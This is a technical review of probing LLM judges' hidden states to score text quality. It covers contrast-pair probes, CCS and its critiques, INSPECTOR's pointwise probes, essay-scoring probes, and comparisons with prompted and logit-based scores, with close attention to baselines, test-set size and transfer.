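The researcher ends one copy with "1" and the other with "2", runs the frozen judge on both, and saves the hidden state at the final token of each. Maiya and colleagues take this state after the last layer, just before normalization. For pair $i$, let $h_i^+$ be the hidden state from the copy ending in "1" and $h_i^-$ the one from the copy ending in "2".

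LAGER and the expected score use the position just before the judge writes its answer. In a contrast pair, the answer is already part of the text, so the hidden state can reflect whether that answer fits what came before it.

The next step is centring. Let $\mu^+$ be the average of all the hidden states from copies ending in "1", and $\mu^-$ the average for "2". Each average is subtracted from its own side:

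$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

This removes the effect that the token "1" or "2" has in every prompt, as well as any constant bias in the judge toward the first or second position.

Then the two sides are subtracted from each other:

$$d_i = \tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$$

Subtraction removes what the two copies share, such as the article's topic, the summaries' style and the question's wording. What remains is the part of the change from "2" to "1" that varies from pair to pair. Maiya and colleagues expect this to be mainly whether the appended answer matches the judge's own assessment of the texts. But other properties of the named text can also remain, such as whether it is the longer summary. This is true for one copy and false for the other, so neither step removes it.

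With labels, the probe is a logistic regression on the differences:

$$P(\text{first text is better}) = \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$$

Without labels, the method takes the first principal component of the differences. This is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$, the direction along which the differences vary most. The sign of $v \cdot d_i$ then determines which of two groups each pair falls into.

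Without labels, the sign of the direction is arbitrary, because if $v$ maximizes the sum, so does $-v$. The two rank every pair in opposite orders, and the calculation can't determine which end means "better". A few labelled pairs are enough to settle this. If a direction sorts three quarters of pairs correctly, a majority vote over 11 labelled pairs picks the right sign about 97% of the time.

### An example with four pairs

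Suppose the hidden states have only two numbers, and four pairs of summaries give the values below.

| Pair | Better summary | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | $h^+ - h^-$ | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | (9, 8) | (2, 5) | (7, 3) | (1, 2) |
| B | first | (17, 5) | (9, 1) | (8, 4) | (2, 3) |
| C | second | (9, 5) | (4, 7) | (5, −2) | (−1, −3) |
| D | second | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) | (−2, −2) |

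The average of $h^+$ is (10, 5) and the average of $h^-$ is (4, 4). Their difference, (6, 1), is the constant effect of ending in "1" instead of "2". It dominates the raw differences, whose first number is positive for all four pairs. Once we subtract it from each raw difference, A and B lie on one side of the origin and C and D on the other.

The first principal component of the centred differences is $v = (3, 5)/\sqrt{34}$, or about (0.51, 0.86), and accounts for 97% of their variance. The scores $v \cdot d_i$ are 2.2, 3.6, −3.1 and −2.7, so the method separates the pairs correctly without using the second column of the table, but it does not determine the sign of $v$.

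Now suppose the first summary is longer in A and C, and the second is longer in B and D. Suppose also that length has a strong effect, adding 6 to the first number of the difference when the first summary is longer and subtracting 6 when it is shorter. The centred differences become (7, 2), (−4, 3), (5, −3) and (−8, −2). The first principal component is now almost exactly the horizontal axis, so it separates the pairs by length, grouping A with C and B with D. A logistic regression trained with the right labels would still separate the pairs by quality, because the second number is positive only for A and B.

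### Where the idea comes from

Contrast pairs were first used on questions with a definite answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover correct answers from a model's hidden states even when its output is false. They appended "Yes" and "No" to questions such as "Are cats mammals?", centred the hidden states, and looked for a direction that separates true from false statements.

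Their main method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on a rule of logic: a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. A linear probe turns each hidden state into a probability, $p^+$ for the "Yes" copy and $p^-$ for the "No" copy, and training minimizes the average of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out the useless solution in which both probabilities are always 0.5.

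Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' prompted answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the threshold was moved so that each answer came up equally often. About half of CCS's gain over prompting therefore didn't require hidden states. The first principal component, which ignores the rule about probabilities, reached 70.1%, so CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs, and the rule added about one percentage point. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

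Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of these averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Its corrected answers were right 90.5% of the time, while its first principal component was right only 65.3% of the time. A model's answers can therefore be more accurate than its hidden states, particularly when it has been trained to give those answers.

Burns and colleagues chose the sign by scoring each test set with both signs and keeping the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels and raises chance accuracy slightly above 50%, to about 54% on a set of 100 questions. They also describe how one could, in principle, find the sign without labels by using statements joined with "and".

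### Accuracy against prompting and fine-tuning

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters, on seven datasets. Three cover text quality, with news summaries in NEWSROOM and SummEval and short stories in HANNA. People had rated these texts one at a time on criteria such as coherence, fluency or surprise, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons. Three more datasets test common sense: choosing the ending that fits a story (ROCStories), choosing the more sensible answer about a passage (MCTACO), and deciding which of two events came first (CaTeRS). The last, MT-Bench, contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

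The researchers compared the unlabelled probes with three ways of prompting the same model. On the text-quality datasets, the model scored each text from 1 to 5, and the researchers used either this score or G-Eval's expected score. On all datasets, the model also compared the two texts in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of "1" and "2" over the two runs. These baselines are reasonably strong because two of the three use probabilities instead of a written answer. Averaging over both orders also cancels a constant preference for one position, so the probes' advantage can't come from removing that preference by centring.

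On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 and did better than prompting. On the other six datasets, the unlabelled probes beat every form of prompting in all but one test case, which involved the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a model family, the unlabelled probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one. With the same model, probing and prompting use similar amounts of compute, because a contrast pair and a prompted comparison in both orders each take two runs.

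Part of the gap could come from a difference in wording. Maiya and colleagues use a half-finished sentence ("the more coherent summary is Choice") to collect hidden states, while the prompted judge answers a question. Reading the probabilities of "1" and "2" after that same half-finished sentence would show how much the wording contributes. Maiya and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as models get better at following instructions, and the models they tested all date from 2024.

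All 15 models had also been instruction-tuned, and most had some preference training, which might be the source of their judgment. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that probes can find preference information in models that have only been pretrained, so later training is probably not the only source.

Training the probes with labels improved them further, especially on text quality. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on 5,000 labelled examples and compared them with three Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number, either in full or with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The labelled probes did better than the fine-tuned models at every model size, on both text quality and common sense. On text quality, even the unlabelled probes did better than the fine-tuned models.

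That last result suggests that the fine-tuning was weak. It consisted of a single pass through the examples, and Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful. Mukherjee and Sitaram got mixed results with a much smaller probe, which had 41 parameters. It beat a fully fine-tuned 24B judge by 75.3% to 65.9% when both used the same 3,349 labels, but the judge was trained with a standard recipe that had not been adjusted for the task. In a separate comparison, the probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while LoRA raised it to 72.4%. It is safer to conclude that a labelled probe can compete with fine-tuning when there are a few thousand labels and little time to adjust the training than that it beats fine-tuning in general.

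### Transfer to other tasks

A probe that captures a general judgment should also work on tasks it was not fitted to. Maiya and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to each of six datasets with Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on the other five. The table gives the F1 scores, with the test datasets as columns. The first six rows are labelled probes, each named after the dataset it was fitted to. The last row covers all the unlabelled probes fitted to datasets other than the test dataset.

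| Probe fitted to | On NEWSROOM | On SummEval | On HANNA | On ROCStories | On MCTACO | On CaTeRS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM, labelled | – | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SummEval, labelled | 0.63 | – | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| HANNA, labelled | 0.65 | 0.63 | – | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ROCStories, labelled | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | – | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
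| MCTACO, labelled | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.99 | – | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| CaTeRS, labelled | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | – | 0.65 |
| Any other dataset, unlabelled | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

When a probe is fitted without labels, its score barely depends on which dataset it was fitted to. On SummEval, probes fitted without labels score 0.76 whichever dataset was used, while those fitted with labels score between 0.58 and 0.77. The average over all 30 combinations is 0.83 without labels and 0.73 with them.

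The low scores of the labelled probes are worse than they look, because with equal numbers of each answer, always answering "Choice 1" gives an F1 of 0.67 if that answer counts as the positive class. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some of the labelled probes may have learned almost nothing that carries over.

Among the labelled probes, only those trained on ROCStories and MCTACO transfer well to most of the other tasks. NEWSROOM and SummEval are both made up of news summaries and share the names of three of their four criteria, yet a labelled probe trained on one reaches an F1 of only 0.63 to 0.66 on the other. Probes trained on ROCStories and MCTACO, which don't involve summaries, reach 0.77 or 0.78 on the same two datasets. This is probably because ROCStories and MCTACO both require choosing the answer that makes more sense, so their labels reflect a general sense of which answer is right.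 CaTeRS requires only judging which event came first, and its labelled probe has the lowest average of all. Quality ratings also reflect the habits of particular raters and the quirks of particular texts, which a probe with thousands of weights can fit too.

The unlabelled probes seem to recover the judge's own judgment rather than learn a new one. They can't have learned from ratings, and for most pairs of datasets the directions they found had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 would mean the same line. The labelled probes fitted to text quality seem closer to learning a new judgment, since what they gained from the labels mostly didn't transfer.

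Some of the unlabelled directions were similar only after a sign flip. Since every unlabelled score in the table is well above chance, the evaluation must have included a step that set the sign. Someone with no labels would still have to set the sign themselves.

### Misleading answers

The same researchers then tried probes on LLMBar, the benchmark whose adversarial pairs contain an attractive but worse answer. They fitted the probes only to the two ordinary subsets, Normal and Natural, and tested them on the rest. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompting and both kinds of probe did worse on the adversarial pairs, but the probes' performance dropped less than prompting's on all but one subset. Results were similar for four smaller models, and the probes' advantage was clearest for the smallest, Gemma 2 2B.

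This design fits the probe to ordinary pairs, so it can't learn to simply pick the shorter answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram got a much larger gain by training on the adversarial pairs themselves, but the shorter answer usually wins in those pairs, so the gain may partly reflect length. A probe that had learned from ordinary pairs to prefer longer answers would have scored poorly on the adversarial ones. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that Maiya and colleagues controlled for position but not for length or other surface features, so it remains unclear how much these features affect the results on the other datasets.

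### The most prominent feature may be the wrong one

A probe trained without labels finds whatever varies most in the differences, which may not be the judge's opinion of the texts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to Burns's work in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, before anyone applied contrast pairs to text quality.

Part of their argument is a short proof about CCS. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, for example whether the question mentions an animal, and let $f$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$ satisfies both terms of the CCS formula perfectly:

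$$\bigl[f - (1 - (1 - f))\bigr]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(f, 1-f)^2 = 0$$

So the logical rule can't distinguish truth from other features. The proof does not show that training will find a probe that tracks one of those other features, or that a linear probe can do so. It also does not apply to the first principal component method, which does not use the rule. But that method by definition favours the largest source of variation, which may not be truth.

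Their experiments show that this happens. In one, they asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The first principal component then separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. In another, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model tuned to follow instructions, as all of Maiya's were, the effect was equally clear only when Alice's opinion was stated much more emphatically.

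Subtracting one copy of a prompt from the other may not fully remove the effect of an added word, even when both copies contain it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Ending a prompt in "positive" instead of "negative" may have a slightly different effect when the added word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed". Centring over the whole dataset removes only the average of the two effects. This leaves a remainder with opposite signs for the two words, which can be large enough to become the first principal component.

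Their remedy is to average the two hidden states of each contrast pair, cluster these averages, and centre each cluster separately. With Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of the first principal component from 0.51 to 0.81 when the prompts contained distracting words. When the prompts contained Alice's opinion, the component's accuracy barely differed (0.68 and 0.69), although that of CCS rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The remedy assumes that a pair's average carries no information about the right answer. This seems doubtful for pairwise judging, because both copies contain both texts and their average may well encode which text is better. Centring each cluster could then remove the judgment along with the distraction.

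### How far the transfer results answer the objection

The transfer results rule out the simplest version of the objection, because a feature peculiar to one dataset, like Banana and Shed, could not classify news summaries, story endings and the order of events. Length is also unlikely to be the main feature, since it probably would not pick the right story ending 99% of the time.

The transfer results don't rule out a feature that all six tasks share. The prompts follow nearly the same template and end in the same two tokens. The direction might track the answer the judge was about to give, its prediction of a typical person's answer, or the answer that sounds like a correct reply. These are often the same, but they differ when a prompt contains somebody's opinion, and none of the six transfer datasets adds one. LLMBar comes closer to such a test because its attractive wrong answers are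 themselves distracting. The probes handled them better than prompting did but still lost accuracy.

The direction may represent the model's own opinion or its prediction of a typical reader's, but the difference may not matter for judging text if the resulting judgments match people's. Maiya and colleagues also found that blocking the direction barely changed the judge's prompted choices, so the judge may not rely on it to make them.

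Later work has mostly strengthened the objection. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the accuracy of CCS on Llama-2-7B ranged from 100% on simple comparisons to 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They rewrote the search as an eigenproblem, which scores each candidate direction by how consistently values along it change between the two copies. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, several directions had similarly high scores. Checking for this requires no labels, so it is a useful warning sign. But even when one direction clearly scores highest, it can represent the wrong feature, as in the four-pair example, where length accounted for 86% of the variance.

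Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including CCS and the first principal component. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered most by less than 2.

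In another experiment, closer to text quality, they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method followed a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, so asking about accuracy in the prompt did not make it the most prominent property. A judge asked about surprise or fluency could likewise return a general impression of quality instead. The scores in the transfer table would not reveal this, because each one covers a whole dataset without separating the criteria.

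Such failures are hard to notice without labels, which is when an unlabelled probe would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many unlabelled probes, and also adding labels from an easier task. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. In the transfer table, labels from two other tasks, ROCStories and MCTACO, worked well on summaries, but those from CaTeRS did not, and none of these tests included a deliberate distraction. A modest set of human labels from the actual task would determine the direction's sign and show whether it matches people's judgments.

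A method trained without labelled examples also can't learn a standard that the model doesn't already have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a different method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance. A probe trained on labelled examples could probably learn this preference, but for the same reason it can also learn preferences that nobody meant to teach it.

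## Training a probe to score one text at a time

A contrast pair shows which of two texts is better, but many tasks, such as sorting thousands of answers or picking the best of twenty drafts, need a score for each text. A pointwise probe produces this score from a single run of the model. It has to learn from labelled texts, and what it learns depends on where the labels come from. The two main studies of such probes used labels from other language models, which cost much less than labels from people.

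### How INSPECTOR trains its probes

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECTOR, a method that trains probes on small models to imitate the scores of a much larger model.

To get answers of mixed quality, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

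- semantic consistency, or whether the answer sticks to the facts given in the question
- logicality, or whether each step follows
- informativeness, or whether the answer shows the steps a reader needs to check it
- fluency
- factuality

These scores are the labels. A small frozen model then processes the same scoring prompt. Li and colleagues used four such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

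A prompt of 500 tokens gives 500 hidden states at every layer, so INSPECTOR first pools them into one vector per layer. It either takes the hidden state at the last position or combines those at all positions, for example by averaging. Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens the vector to 50 numbers by keeping the 50 directions along which the texts' vectors differ most. INSPECTOR can also add a few summary statistics, such as how evenly the layer spreads its attention over the prompt.

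To find a good probe, INSPECTOR fits a logistic regression to each layer and each kind of pooling, and ranks them by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). It starts with the best layer and adds others from the top five only if they help. It then tries four kinds of classifier on the chosen layers and keeps the best one. It trains two probes for each aspect of each benchmark, one that predicts the score from 1 to 5 and one that only separates high quality (4 or 5) from low (1 to 3).

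All 30 winning probes were linear, although the candidates also included random forests and small neural networks. Seventeen used the average over all positions, and 13 used only the last position.

### What the probes achieved

Li and colleagues report F1 scores of roughly 50–60% for sorting texts into five quality levels and 80–90% for separating high from low quality. Each score is an average over the levels, weighted by the number of texts at each level. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of aspect and benchmark, calculated from their detailed results. These averages are at or slightly below the lower end of the reported ranges.

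| Small model | Five levels: prompted | Five levels: probe | High or low: prompted | High or low: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 52% | 52% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 49% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 53% | 52% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 51% | 58% | 78% |

The probes beat prompting by 20 to 36 points on average. The gain is smallest for the largest model on the high-low task, where it exceeds 20 points in only 7 of the 15 combinations. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the informativeness of MATH answers, for instance, prompting reached 86.7% and the probe 88.1%.

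The same method also worked on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests that are closer to ordinary writing than maths is. With Qwen3-1.7B, the high-low probes averaged 77%, compared with 52% for prompting. Factuality was hard to grade on five levels, and none of the four models' probes scored above 29%.

### Weak baselines and small test sets

Li and colleagues put the prompted scores at a disadvantage by sampling them at a temperature of 0.6 and giving the small models no examples of how DeepSeek uses the scale. A judge that ranks answers well but gives most of them a 4 or 5 would do badly on this test. The probe learns DeepSeek's cut-offs between levels from the labels. A fairer baseline would take the small model's expected score and fit the cut-offs to the same labels. In Villuri's logic experiment, moving a single threshold raised accuracy by 31 points.

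Li and colleagues did include two baselines that learn from the labels, by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B and RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Both did very poorly. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 20% on five levels and 50% on high against low, about the same as random guessing. RoBERTa did worse, and its high-low results show why. In each test set, about 60% of the texts are of low quality. A model that calls everything low has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 for that class, and its F1 for the other class is zero. Its weighted F1 is therefore

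$$0.6 \cdot \frac{2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.45$$

With the exact number of texts in each test set, this calculation reproduces all 15 of RoBERTa's high-low results to two decimals. The fine-tuned RoBERTa gave the same answer to every text, so beating it is little evidence that a method can judge text quality.

The tests are also small. DeepSeek gave between 83% and 97% of the GSM8K answers a 5, depending on the aspect. To stop the probes from learning to always answer 5, Li and colleagues kept only as many texts at each score as the rarest score had. This left fewer than 100 texts per score in 13 of the 15 combinations. They held back a fifth of the remaining texts for testing, so the test sets range from 17 texts for fluency on GSM8K to 142 for informativeness on GPQA.

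The test sets average 55 texts, and at that size an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Li and colleagues point out that Llama-3.2-1B beat the larger Llama-3.1-8B on fluency in MATH, 96.3% to 92.7%. That test set has 27 texts, so the difference is one text. Choosing the best result from many layers and classifiers also tends to overstate accuracy.

Balancing the scores is sensible for training, but it makes the test unlike real use. Of 7,513 GSM8K answers, only 110 scored below 4 for fluency. Suppose a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It would be right 90% of the time in a balanced test, but here it flags 99 bad answers and 740 good ones, so nearly nine in ten flags are false alarms. These false alarms may not matter to someone who has more texts than they need and wants to keep only good ones. Li and colleagues used the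 probes this way to filter training data.

### Does judging take less capacity than writing?

To explain their results, Li and colleagues propose the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis, which holds that a model needs much less capacity to evaluate a text accurately than to generate one. Writing a solution requires planning over many steps, while finding a flaw in one may only require noticing a contradiction or a wrong sum. On this view, a small model's hidden states already contain the information needed for a good judgment, and the model fails only when it has to put the judgment into words.

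The idea is plausible, and the table fits it in one respect, since the probe on a 0.6B model does about as well as the probe on an 8B model. But the same pattern would appear if the probes relied on simple features that a model of any size computes, such as an answer's length or whether it shows its working. DeepSeek's scores for informativeness probably depend on features like these. This explanation also fits the finding that averaging over all positions often works well, because most of those positions come before the judge is about to give its score.

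The experiment compares two ways of getting an evaluation out of a small model, so it does not show how the model's ability to evaluate compares with its ability to generate. A direct test would measure how many of the problems the small model can solve and how well it recognizes correct solutions to the same problems. This would be easy with GSM8K and MATH, which have answer keys. The test would also need a judge that had learned nothing from DeepSeek, because training on DeepSeek's labels gives the probe some of the large model's ability.

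The best evidence against a general sense of quality comes from a transfer test by Li and colleagues. They trained probes for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, and vice versa. Both are sets of maths problems, with answers from the same model and labels from the same judge. Yet average F1 fell from 52% to 16% for probes that predicted five levels of quality, and from 80% to 46% for probes that separated high from low. Always giving the same answer would have scored 45% on the high-low task, although Li and colleagues describe the high-low probes as much more robust.

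The probe may still have ranked the MATH texts sensibly despite its low F1 for fluency. That F1, 23.59%, is exactly what a probe gets if it labels all 27 texts good when 11 of them are. This could have happened because the hidden states for MATH were shifted as a whole, putting every text on the same side of the threshold. An AUC would have shown whether the ranking was still sensible. With contrast pairs, subtracting one copy from the other removes such a shift, which may be part of why Maiya's unlabelled probes transferred so well. A pointwise probe can't remove the shift this way because it has no second copy to subtract.

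### Imitating a judge and agreeing with people

Even a perfect imitation of DeepSeek would inherit DeepSeek's errors. Li and colleagues treat its scores as the correct answers, and they acknowledge that relying on one model for the labels may introduce bias. Good imitation also says surprisingly little about agreement with people. If $a$ is the correlation between the probe and DeepSeek, and $b$ the correlation between DeepSeek and human raters, then the correlation between the probe and the raters can lie anywhere between

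$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, this range runs from 0 to 0.96. If the probe's departures from DeepSeek are uncorrelated with human opinion, the probe's correlation with human ratings is 0.48. Measuring the actual correlation requires testing the probe on human ratings.

Student essays are a good place to do so, because schools and testing companies have had people score them for decades. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, used a public collection of essays written in response to eight different assignments. They trained probes on the human scores for seven assignments and tested them on the eighth. Their probes read the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, at the last position of the prompt. They measured agreement with quadratic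 weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that got score $i$ from the human rater and $j$ from the probe, and $E_{ij}$ is the expected share if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Large disagreements lower the value far more than small ones.

The average rose steadily with model size, from 0.622 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.654 for Qwen3-8B, a gain of only 0.03 for a model 13 times larger. The best of six systems designed for scoring essays reached 0.597. However, Chi and colleagues picked the best attention head by its results on the test essays, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not prove their method better. Their probes, unlike Li's, worked on an unfamiliar assignment, but they were trained on seven other assignments instead of one.

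Chi and colleagues also tested how much the probe depends on the model being asked for a judgment. When Llama-2-7B was given the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate it, the probe reached an agreement of 0.652. Without the instruction it reached 0.541, and with only the essay 0.527. The probe can therefore get most of its agreement from a model that is only reading the essay, which suggests that it learns much of its judgment from the labels. The instruction raises agreement, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the model judging the essay, because the instruction also changes where the probe reads the model. Without an instruction at the end, the probe reads it at the essay's last word, where the model is mainly predicting how the text continues and may not sum up what came before.

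*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) compares probes with the models' own scores on 75 answers from a Taiwanese test of English, using 25 models that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In the best layer, the probes' $R^2$, the share of the variation in human scores that they explain, averaged 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. An $R^2$ of 0.77 requires a correlation of at least 0.88 with the human scores, while the models' own scores had a median correlation of 0.41.

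That gap overstates the case for probes. The models' own scores used no labels, and their correlation covers all three tasks, whereas each probe was fitted to one task and its best layer was chosen afterwards. Each task also had only 21 to 30 texts. Huang and colleagues repeated the fitting with shuffled scores to see what chance could produce. The essay probes beat chance in all 25 models, but the short-answer probes did so in only nine. This test can rule out luck, but not the possibility that a probe relies on a shortcut such as length, which often goes along with high marks in a language test.

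### Probes against the other ways of scoring

A probe should also have to beat scores computed from the judge's logits without any training. Girrbach and colleagues made this comparison for three judges: Phi-4, Qwen3 14B and the specialist judge Prometheus 7B. They trained the probe to tell good responses from bad ones using the hidden state at the position where the judge is about to answer.

The probe's training labels came from one of two sources. The first was the Tülu dataset, where GPT-4 had chosen between two responses. Each preferred response was labeled good and each rejected one bad. The second source needed no ratings, because every answer from a strong model was labeled good and every answer from a weak model bad.

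The table compares the probes with the prompted score from 1 to 10, the expected score and the probability of "yes". Pairwise accuracy is averaged over ten benchmarks, and the correlation with ratings is averaged over seven. The last three rows come from the test in which judges ranked 22 models' answers and GPT-5-Mini supplied the reference rankings.

| Measure | Judge | Prompted | Expected | "Yes" | Probe: Tülu labels | Probe: strong against weak |
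|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | failed | failed | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pearson with ratings | Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| | Prometheus 7B | 0.36 | failed | failed | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Spearman with GPT-5-Mini | Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
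| | Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| | Prometheus 7B | 0.25 | failed | failed | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The probe on Phi-4 beats the prompted score by 5 or 6 points at choosing the better of two texts, but the expected score does just as well and needs no labels. Some of the gain over prompting may come from the prompt, because only the prompted judges wrote feedback before giving a score.

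Girrbach and colleagues think probes are most useful when the logits are badly calibrated. With Qwen3 14B, the expected score reaches only 0.64, while the probe reaches 0.78. However, asking the same model for a "yes" or "no" also gives 0.78, so the logits were usable and the problem was how the expected score was calculated from them. The results for Prometheus are better evidence for probes. The expected score and the yes-or-no question both failed on that model, so a probe on its hidden states was the only alternative to its written score, and it raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.73.

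### Why probes match ratings less well

On single ratings, Phi-4's probes correlate at about 0.47 with the reference scores, compared with 0.59 for the expected score. Girrbach and colleagues think the training partly explains the gap. The labels are only "good" and "bad", and the loss keeps falling as the probe becomes more certain of a correct label. Training therefore pushes the outputs toward the extremes, and a text that deserves a 3 out of 5 gets a score close to that of a text that deserves a 1 or a 5.

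Suppose people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the probe's raw outputs $g$ for them are −2, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The Pearson correlation of the raw outputs with the ratings is 0.99. The logistic function turns the raw outputs into probabilities of about 0.12, 0.88, 0.98, 0.998 and 0.9997. The order is the same, but the last three are now almost equal, and the correlation falls to 0.78.

If this is the main cause, the probe should do better on measures that depend only on order, and the ranking test gives some support for this. Simple remedies would then include using the raw output or training a regression on graded scores. Chi's and Huang's probes were regressions of this kind.

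That test takes its prompts from the Tülu dataset and resembles picking the best of many drafts. Phi-4's Tülu probe did worse than the expected score on ratings, but here the two were about equal, with Spearman correlations of 0.43 for the probe and 0.42 for the expected score. For Qwen3 14B, the same kind of probe was the best method, at 0.46.

All the correlations in this test are modest. The highest is 0.48, for the expected score of Selene 70B, a larger specialist judge. Girrbach and colleagues did not train a probe for that model.

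### Learning from strong and weak models

Labelling answers by the model that wrote them sounds crude, since strong models sometimes write bad answers and weak ones good answers. But a probe can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that text $x$ is good, and suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels is wrong, regardless of the text. The probability that $x$ has the label "good" is then

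$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q(x) + \varepsilon\,(1-q(x)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q(x)$$

This probability rises with $q(x)$ as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for two texts become 0.70 and 0.55. The difference shrinks, so training the probe takes more examples, but the order of the texts stays the same.

Girrbach and colleagues collected answers to about 260,000 prompts from each of three strong models (GPT-OSS 120B, EXAONE-3.5 8B and GLM-4 9B) and three weak ones (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and AFM-4.5B). On the pairwise benchmarks, the resulting probes scored within a point of those trained on GPT-4's choices. Results varied considerably between training runs, but less when the strong and weak models were further apart in ability.

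The errors are unlikely to be entirely random, though. Models differ in style as well as quality, for instance in how long their answers are and how often they use lists. If the strong models in the training set use lists often, the probe can learn to give lists higher scores, and it will then overrate a weak model that also uses them often. On the ranking test, which mixes answers from 22 models, the probes trained on strong and weak models did worse than the Tülu probes for two of the three judges, by about 0.1.

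Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the Tülu probes had an advantage because their training prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts. But the strong and weak models had also answered prompts from that dataset, so the prompts alone can't explain the difference. The Tülu labels came from GPT-4 and the reference rankings from GPT-5-Mini. Both are OpenAI models and may rate similar answers highly, which could also explain the advantage.

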